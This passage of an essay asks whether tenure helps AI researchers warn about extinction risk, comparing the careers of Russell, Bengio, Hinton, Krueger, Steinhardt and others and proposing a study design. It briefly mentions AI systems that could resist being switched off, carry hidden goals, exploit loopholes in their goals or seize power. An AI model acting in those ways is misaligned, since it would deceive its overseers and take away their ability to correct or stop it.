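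About 49 percent of the targeted scholars had at least moderate private support from colleagues at their own institution, but 34 percent had public support. Even so, only 35 percent said they were now less likely to express similar views, and another 35 percent said they were more likely to. Some scholars evidently speak out regardless of the consequences, and a secure job may matter to them mainly because it lets them keep doing so.

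In the Yale survey, 70 percent of noncitizen respondents were concerned about deportation in connection with their academic work. An AI researcher on a visa who criticizes government policy can't rely on tenure to stay in the country.

### What AI researchers say they feared

In describing a taboo among AI researchers, Krueger said they feared for their careers if they talked about extinction, and Bengio said colleagues kept quiet for fear of being judged. Neither described tenured professors fearing dismissal. Tenure can relieve part of the worry about careers, but it does little to reduce the fear of being judged.

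Psychologists who report a genetic difference between groups may also fear being called bigots, whereas a computer scientist who warns of extinction is more likely to be called a crank. A reputation for bigotry may be harder to lose than one for bad judgment, which can fade quickly if respected people take up the same view, as happened with AI risk in 2023. An AI researcher's fears may therefore not last as long as the psychology survey suggests, though tenure may still do little to relieve them, as the survey found.

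### Speaking without tenure

Some of the most prominent recent warnings came from people without tenure. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning.

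Skilled AI engineers can take risks that would frighten an assistant professor, because they can find another job quickly. Suppose a public warning raises an assistant professor's chance of losing the tenure vote by 5 percentage points, and losing it would take away ten years of the career they wanted. The expected loss is six months. If an engineer has a 30 percent chance of dismissal but could find a similar job in three months, the expected loss is less than one month. Engineers lose this protection if other companies refuse to hire critics, or if AI systems begin to do their jobs.

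A large group of signatories also protects each of its members. If an employer is willing to fire ten people over a letter, ten signatories would all lose their jobs, but each of 1,000 would have only a 1 percent risk of being fired. Having many cosigners also protects against ridicule, which tenure does not, because an engineer who signs alongside hundreds of colleagues is hard to write off as a crank. Letters also show people who agree in private how many others agree, which could help professors who are all waiting for someone else to speak first.

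But a letter can include only claims that all its signatories accept, and organizers need time to collect names. A letter is less useful to a researcher who has discovered a problem nobody else knows about, or whose view is unpopular even among people worried about AI.

Someone who resigns before speaking no longer has to fear dismissal. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he began warning the public about AI. Academics do this too. Alice Dreger recounts in Social Science Space that she quit Northwestern University because a medical school dean, worried about a branding agreement with a hospital company, censored an article she had edited.

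Employees can resign from a job only once, and those who do lose their salary and their access to the systems they are worried about. They may still have to keep company secrets. Someone with savings or a rare skill can bear this more easily than a junior employee with a family and a visa that depends on the job.

### Why independence matters to listeners

Listeners may believe a warning more readily if the speaker gave something up to make it. A tenured professor may lose very little by testifying, whereas an employee who resigns gives up a well-paid job. But large companies will always have a few employees who leave in protest. If one in 1,000 employees would resign with a public warning even when the company's systems were safe, listeners should expect about five such resignations from a safe company with 5,000 employees. They would therefore learn more from evidence they could check than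 from a single resignation.

Company employees have better access to that evidence, but listeners have reasons to doubt their motives. A current employee who says a system is safe may be protecting the company, and one who calls it dangerously powerful may be helping to advertise it. Former employees may still own shares or work for a competitor. Professors can avoid these conflicts, but many also take money from companies. A tenured professor with company grants has a secure salary but may not sound much more independent than an employee. In the AAC&U survey, 37 percent of faculty thought their administration was under increasing pressure from funders or donors to avoid negative publicity.

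A professor without such ties has an advantage over the employee and the campaigner because the professor's salary doesn't depend on whether AI turns out to be dangerous. The professor can criticize a company before a committee one year and tell the same committee the next year that new experiments have made them less worried. A campaigner whose donors care about extinction may find it harder to say they are less worried.

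## What the careers of researchers who took up AI risk show

The surveys relied on academics' own accounts of their caution, but careers show what a few researchers did and when. If fear for their jobs had kept worried professors quiet, they should have started speaking soon after getting tenure. But the four best-known professors who took up AI risk late did so 11 to about 36 years after getting a permanent post.

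| Researcher | Permanent post | First public warning or safety paper | Gap | What changed in their work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley, by about 1992 | 2013 | About 21 years | New research program and a center at Berkeley |
| Max Tegmark | Pennsylvania, 2003 | 2014 | 11 years | Co-founded a nonprofit, then moved from cosmology to AI |
| Yoshua Bengio | Montreal, 1997 | 2023 | 26 years | Turned to safety research and founded LawZero |
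| Geoffrey Hinton | Toronto, 1987 | 2023 | About 36 years | Left Google and now mostly gives public warnings |
| David Krueger | None yet | About 2014 | Began without tenure | Worked on AI risk from the start |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Berkeley, between 2023 and 2025 | 2016 | Began 7 to 9 years earlier | Worked on AI safety from the start |

Some of the dates in the second column are estimates. Russell joined the Berkeley faculty in 1986, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Stuart Russell OBE FRS*, so the usual six-year probation would have ended around 1992. For Bengio and Steinhardt, the date is when they were promoted to associate professor, which normally comes with tenure. An error of two or three years would make little difference to gaps this long.

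### Russell and Tegmark

Stuart Russell, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, recalls in Tech Europe's *It's time to get rid of the CEO* that the first edition, published in 1994, ended with a chapter called "What if we succeed?" At the time he thought dangerous AI was a very long way off and assumed that researchers would find reliable ways to prevent the risks once they became apparent. He had probably been tenured for about two years, and asking the question in print didn't stop him from later becoming chair of his department.

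Russell changed his mind between 2012 and 2014, during a sabbatical in Paris that gave him "a lot of time to think about where the field was heading." Two French research chairs supported him there, according to BBVA OpenMind's *Stuart Russell*. *AI and Uncertainty* describes how he was riding the Metro to a choir rehearsal one winter evening in 2014, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it occurred to him that AI should be built to support moments like that one. His later research developed the idea that a machine should be uncertain about what people want, which gives it a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off.

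Russell began warning publicly about AI risk in 2013, at a panel at a major AI conference. In April 2014, he and Max Tegmark published an article on the dangers with the physicist Stephen Hawking. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gave other scientists a list of problems to work on. The next year, Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In *Stuart Russell*, he tells the Future of Life Institute that the central problem is "retaining power, forever, over entities that are far more powerful than ourselves."

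Tenure probably helped Russell by giving him time. An assistant professor can rarely spend two years away from home questioning whether the field has the wrong goal, and then rebuild a research program around the answer. But Russell had been free to do this for two decades, so tenure doesn't explain why he did it in 2013.

Tegmark comes closest to the path that senior academics recommend, since he built a conventional record in cosmology, kept his stranger ideas in the background and got tenure. In 2014, the year of the article with Russell, he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. He later turned his research group at MIT toward AI. Without tenure he could hardly have done that, because his colleagues had hired him to study the universe. He also had less to fear from AI researchers than a computer scientist would, since they didn't review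 his grants or write his letters. However, the idea he had kept quiet about before tenure concerned mathematics and physical reality, and there is no sign that he was waiting for tenure to talk about AI.

Both men were free to speak but had trouble getting machine learning researchers to listen. Krueger, then a student in Montreal, remembers people around him dismissing Russell as a representative of an older kind of AI that neural networks were replacing. Russell had a permanent post and had co-written the field's best-known textbook, but this gave him little authority with the people building the new systems.

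### Bengio's nine years of disagreement

Yoshua Bengio had job security long before he became concerned about AI risk, so his career is the most useful of the six for separating their effects. He became an assistant professor in Montreal in 1993, an associate professor in 1997 and a full professor in 2002, according to his CV at Mila, the AI institute he founded.

Krueger started a master's degree under Bengio in 2013. The next year, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* set off a public debate, and Bengio went on Canadian radio to play down the danger. When he sent the broadcast to his research group's mailing list, Krueger replied that he mostly agreed with the alarmists. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger remembers Bengio thinking that people had read too much science fiction. Bengio says in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with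 Humanity’s Future”* that he didn't pay much attention. He thought the danger was so far away that nobody could do much about it, and that AI would bring many benefits first.

He made a similar argument to a wider audience in January 2016. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Knight (2016) asked him whether AI might start improving itself and become hard to control. Bengio answered that machines improve very slowly and only in specialized ways. He agreed that people should discuss the long-term consequences of AI, but he was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. A doctoral student in his laboratory, apparently Krueger, commented in the online discussion *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* that Bengio's views had already shifted after several conversations about the subject. If so, arguing privately with a student influenced him somewhat, but not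 enough to change his work.

Bengio took public positions on AI before he began warning about extinction. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls helping to produce the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018. He led an international working group on responsible AI from 2020 to 2022 and supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He didn't warn about extinction during this period because he didn't expect it within any timeframe that mattered to him, so his silence was not self-censorship that tenure could have prevented.

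In 2019 he read Russell's book *Human Compatible* before publication. He says he understood the argument intellectually but went on "somehow looking the other way." He still thought human-level AI was decades or centuries off, and he felt good about his research.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4, released the following March, seemed clearly better at reasoning, although as far as he could tell its makers had changed little except the amount of computing power and data. For more than two years he had also been developing a method that might give neural networks the deliberate reasoning they lacked. If his method could close the remaining gap, human-level AI might be near. He now gave it a 90 percent chance of arriving in 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043).

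The new dates alarmed him because he had already accepted the rest of the argument. He told Obsolete that in 2019 he had begun to see that nobody knew how to make such systems safe, and now they might arrive within five years. He signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. In his essay he also describes his fear for his 20-month-old grandchild, but he doesn't mention his job security, which was the same in 2023 as in 2003.

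Bengio blames the long delay on psychology. He writes that researchers want to believe their work does good and find it painful to consider that it may do great harm. In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), he calls this "motivated cognition," the tendency to keep out thoughts that threaten one's self-image. People don't always remember accurately why they changed their minds, but this explanation is unflattering to Bengio, so he had little reason to invent it.

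If he is right, waiting has a drawback that tenure doesn't remove and may increase. Bengio had spent 33 years trying to build more capable AI by 2019, while Krueger had spent almost no time on it when he first took the danger seriously. Bao and colleagues likewise found that successful machine learning researchers adapted slowly. An assistant professor who plans to take up AI risk in ten years has to stay willing to conclude that the work that earned them tenure may have been harmful.

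Tenure was more useful to Bengio after he changed his mind. He told TIME in 2023 that he had stayed out of industry because "I want to be free in what I do," and that he intended to shift his work toward technical safety research. In a Bloomberg interview, *AI Scientist Bengio on Engineering Safer Agents* (2026), he added that professors make a decent living and that he had cared more about having a mission he believed in. He could criticize the companies without resigning from one, and he needed no one's permission to abandon a research program that had taken up most of his career. A young professor would have found it much harder to make that change in research.

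He has also been free to become less worried. In January 2026 he told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin," because his work at LawZero had made him very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals. Some of LawZero's donors care about extinction, but his optimism rests on LawZero's own method, so announcing it also gives them a reason to keep donating.

### Hinton's departure from Google

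Geoffrey Hinton announced in May 2023 that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his remarks would affect the company. He had kept a connection with the University of Toronto while he worked at Google, but academic freedom at the university didn't release him from his obligations to the company. Many senior AI researchers are in the same situation because they hold both a university post and a company job.

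TIME reports that Bengio had spoken out a few weeks earlier, and quotes him as saying that he and Hinton reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other." Hinton's argument that year was mainly about hardware. People exchange knowledge slowly, at 39 bits per second in speech, according to Bengio's summary of a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge. Computers running copies of the same model can share what each has learned many orders of magnitude faster. Hinton concluded that a digital system that matched human intelligence would soon exceed it.

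Hinton was 75 when he spoke out about AI risk, and he had sold a company to Google a decade earlier. He didn't need a salary, so it is hard to see what difference tenure made to him. The same is true to a lesser degree of Russell, Tegmark and Bengio when they spoke out. A professor near the top of the field has invitations, savings and other job offers, and would probably be safe with an ordinary contract.

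### Krueger's career without tenure

David Krueger has argued about extinction with other AI researchers since his master's degree, and has never had tenure. In *Facing ai extinction* (2023), he recalls that before neural networks began to succeed in 2012, he didn't think human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime. He told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that once he had entered the field, he found no good counterarguments to his worries about extinction.

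His views didn't keep him out of academic jobs. He worked on safety as an intern at DeepMind in 2018, finished his doctorate in 2021 and joined the Cambridge faculty that year. He was an assistant professor at Cambridge in April 2023, when his article about extinction appeared in New Scientist. In it he asked why so many of his fellow researchers dismissed the danger. Junior academics are often told to postpone public criticism of this kind. The statement on extinction that he initiated followed a month later.

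Krueger then helped to set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, but left in early 2024 after about six months. He told Mattila he left mainly because he couldn't continue his public outreach there and because he thought the institute's technical research and safety tests were inadequate to the risk. Later that year he moved to the Université de Montréal. Hinton, who had decades of seniority, also left an employer outside academia in order to speak. Krueger had no tenure, but his university post still allowed him more public speech than his government job did.

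Mila's profile *David Scott Krueger* lists him as an assistant professor and describes his work as reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. When Krueger was a student, an official profile would probably not have mentioned extinction so plainly. In 2025 he also became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*. CIFAR supported Hinton's work on neural networks when they were unpopular, and it now supports research on the danger they may pose.

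In 2025 Krueger founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to end the race to build superintelligent AI, and in 2026 he wrote in an online comment that he was working on it full-time. Someone with his AI timelines would lose very little by neglecting a tenure file. He told Mattila in 2026 that superhuman AI would probably arrive by 2030, and his tenure decision would also come in about 2030 if Montreal counts six years from his arrival in 2024.

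Krueger got two faculty jobs and a funded chair while his views were public, which is good evidence that those views don't rule out an academic career. But it's too early to say that he avoided a penalty for them. He has spent about five years in the junior rank, and a university that hired him for his views could still decide that campaigning had displaced his research.

### Younger faculty

Jacob Steinhardt's career is better evidence about promotion, because he had worked openly on AI safety since graduate school when Berkeley promoted him. As a Stanford doctoral student, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt* calls the field's foundational research roadmap. He joined the Berkeley faculty after some time at OpenAI, and Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt* lists him as an assistant professor and a 2023 fellow with a project on alignment.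 By April 2025 he was an associate professor, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025).

His record also included much that any machine learning department would value. He helped design MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects that companies have widely used to compare language models. His research covers how to explain what models do, why they find loopholes in their goals and how to make them reliable. Skeptical colleagues can judge and use experimental AI risk research of this kind. His promotion shows that such work can succeed at a leading university, but it is much weaker evidence about the prospects of an assistant professor who writes mainly about how future systems might seize power.

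Berkeley was also unusual in having Russell, a senior professor there for decades who could recognize good work on the subject. No public evidence shows that he affected Steinhardt's promotion, but a candidate at a university without such a colleague might well have had a harder time.

Russell helped the next generation more directly through his students. One of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, did his doctoral research at Berkeley on how machines can learn what people want, and joined the MIT faculty in 2021. On a six-year schedule, his tenure decision would come in about 2027. He could start on AI risk as a student because Russell had already taken it up, so Russell's tenure protected the start of his student's career as well as the later part of his own.

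David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto and Sam Bowman of New York University made their names in other areas of machine learning, Duvenaud with work on neural networks and probability and Bowman with tests of language understanding. Bowman turned to safety and joined Anthropic in 2022. Duvenaud, by then an associate professor, joined in 2023 to work on tests for dangerous behavior. He later returned to Toronto and wrote a paper with Krueger and Jan Kulveit on how people could gradually lose influence to AI.

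Duvenaud had a permanent post to return to, but if the work has to be done on a company's models, that is the main thing tenure provides. It's also hard to tell what the post contributed to his change of subject, because he made it just as many other people were changing their plans in response to ChatGPT.

Tegmark, Bengio, Krueger and Steinhardt have all founded or co-founded nonprofits. Steinhardt is now both a professor and chief executive of Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI systems, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*. Russell set up a center inside his university. A professor's job, with or without tenure, was evidently not enough for the work these people wanted to do.

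### The people missing from these examples

All six researchers are well known because they took up AI risk, so their careers can't show how often tenure leads anyone to do so. Thousands of professors have had tenure in computer science since the 1990s, and most never said anything in public about extinction. Speaking to Obsolete, Bengio guessed with a laugh that the share of machine learning researchers who paid attention to the question had risen from about 0.1 percent to perhaps 5 percent. Even if the higher figure is right, most still paid no attention.

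Press coverage adds to the selection effect, because journalists prefer to quote senior people. Suppose there are equal numbers of tenured and untenured AI researchers, and 1 percent of each group speaks out, so tenure makes no difference. If a newspaper quotes 20 percent of the tenured speakers but only 2 percent of the untenured ones, readers will see ten tenured critics for every untenured one. They might conclude that tenured researchers are ten times as likely to speak out.

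Similarly, we know of the early starters Krueger and Steinhardt partly because they became professors. If they were the only two young researchers who tried to build an academic career on AI risk at that time, everyone succeeded, but if 40 tried, the success rate was 5 percent. Some of those we don't know about probably left for companies and nonprofits because they preferred the work there, which wouldn't count as a failure. Others may have kept quiet and chosen another topic after seeing how colleagues treated Krueger, and nobody would have recorded that decision.

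The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award are a small but fairer sample, since the judges chose them for their work on neural networks rather than for their opinions about risk. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were similarly famous, had long academic careers and saw the same news about ChatGPT. Hinton and Bengio began to warn about extinction, but LeCun, as Goldman notes, doesn't think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks. A permanent job, great fame and the new evidence were therefore not enough together to produce a warning. LeCun has stated his views plainly and often, so there is no reason to suppose that more job security would lead him to voice a hidden fear.

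### Tenure, fame and new evidence

The dates fit poorly with the idea that tenure prompts people to speak. Hinton and Bengio got their permanent posts about ten years apart but spoke out within two months of each other. If each had been equally likely to speak in any year from 1997 to 2023, independently of the other, the chance of both choosing the same year would be 1 in 27, or about 4 percent. They were unlikely to act independently, since they are old friends who read the same research. But both had seen the same news about AI in 2023, and nothing had recently changed in their university posts.

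Fame explains the timing no better. Bengio and Hinton received the 2018 Turing Award and stayed quiet about extinction for another four years. Russell had co-authored the standard textbook nearly twenty years before he gave his first warnings. Krueger was an unknown student when he began. Once the other three spoke, fame brought them audiences that Krueger had lacked. When Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement, AI researchers who had dismissed Russell as a representative of old methods faced a warning from the founders of their own methods.

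New evidence best explains the timing of the warnings and changes of direction, which cluster after two surprises. A neural network won the image recognition contest in 2012, and within two years Krueger had entered the field, Russell had changed his mind and Tegmark had started warning about AI. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Bengio and Hinton changed course within about six months.

Other researchers in the field changed their forecasts at the same time. In a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers that Obsolete describes, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Most of those researchers weren't famous, and no more than a few could have gained tenure in that year. The median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 5 percent, about the same as in the 2016 survey. So researchers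 mainly changed their minds about when human-level AI would arrive, as Bengio says he did.

People without tenure also changed their minds because of what they saw in AI systems. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, was working at Google when OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss GPT-2, an early language model. In *machines of ruthless efficiency*, Carlini says he went to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but only because it was incompetent. He now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons, and that the people who worried about later models had the better argument.

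New evidence only partly explains who took up AI risk and when, because researchers needed very different amounts of it. The 2012 contest was enough for Krueger. Bengio, who understood neural networks far better, needed another ten years, and LeCun still isn't persuaded. Bengio's account of motivated cognition may explain part of the difference. Krueger had also read the arguments about extinction before he entered the field, so when neural networks began to work, he already knew why that might be dangerous.

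Tenure could also matter without affecting the timing. Some professors may have needed both a reason to worry and a secure job before they would speak, in which case ChatGPT's release would have prompted more warnings from tenured than from untenured researchers. The careers of Krueger and Steinhardt show that tenure isn't necessary, but not how many others were waiting for it.

None of the four senior converts was putting off work on AI risk until tenure. Before they got tenure, Russell, Bengio and Hinton didn't believe that AI would soon be dangerous, and Tegmark worked in another field. Their careers are therefore weak evidence for or against the advice to wait. They never followed it, and someone who is already worried at 28 may act much faster after tenure than someone who first becomes worried at 59.

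### Data that would separate the explanations

A study of whether tenure matters would have to start with a list of people chosen without regard to their later views. Everyone, including students, who published at the main machine learning conferences in 2012 would be suitable. Bao and colleagues assembled a similar list to study changes of topic. For each person and year, the new study would record the job, tenure status, citations, and any public statement or paper on AI risk. It would have to follow people who went to companies or left research, or it would miss anyone driven out because they took up AI risk.

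Let P be the chance that someone who has never spoken publicly about AI risk does so in a given year. A simple model would be

log[P / (1 − P)] = a(t) + bT + cF + dTN,

where a(t) is an effect of the calendar year that everyone shares, T is 1 for people with tenure and 0 for others, F is a measure of fame such as the logarithm of citations, and N is 1 after ChatGPT and 0 before. If tenure by itself leads people to speak, b should be positive. If fame does, c should be. New evidence that affects everyone alike would appear as a jump in a(t) in 2023. If researchers needed tenure before they would act on that evidence, d should be positive even if b is close to zero. The model would also need each person's age and field, since tenured people are older and some fields are friendlier to the subject.

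The release date of ChatGPT allows a cleaner comparison between assistant professors who got tenure in spring 2022 and others of about the same age and quality who were due for a decision in spring 2024. Only the first group had secure jobs when ChatGPT came out. If tenure matters, more people in that group should have signed statements, given interviews or started safety projects in 2023. A study would have to include everyone in the second group, even those who later failed to get tenure, or it would repeat the selection effect.

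If 3 percent of the untenured group and 6 percent of the tenured group spoke out, such a study would need about 750 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. That is probably more machine learning professors than get tenure in North America in a year. Researchers could add neighboring years and other countries, but the groups would then be less alike.

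Public statements alone still would not show whether a silent professor is afraid to speak or sees nothing to worry about. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people every year, in confidence, how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and compare the answers with what they say in public. New evidence should change the private answers, while tenure should reduce the number of people who are worried in private but silent in public, without changing those answers. A survey of this kind in 2016 would have counted Bengio as unworried, but a student who shared Krueger's fears and had decided not to join the argument would have counted as someone tenure might have helped.
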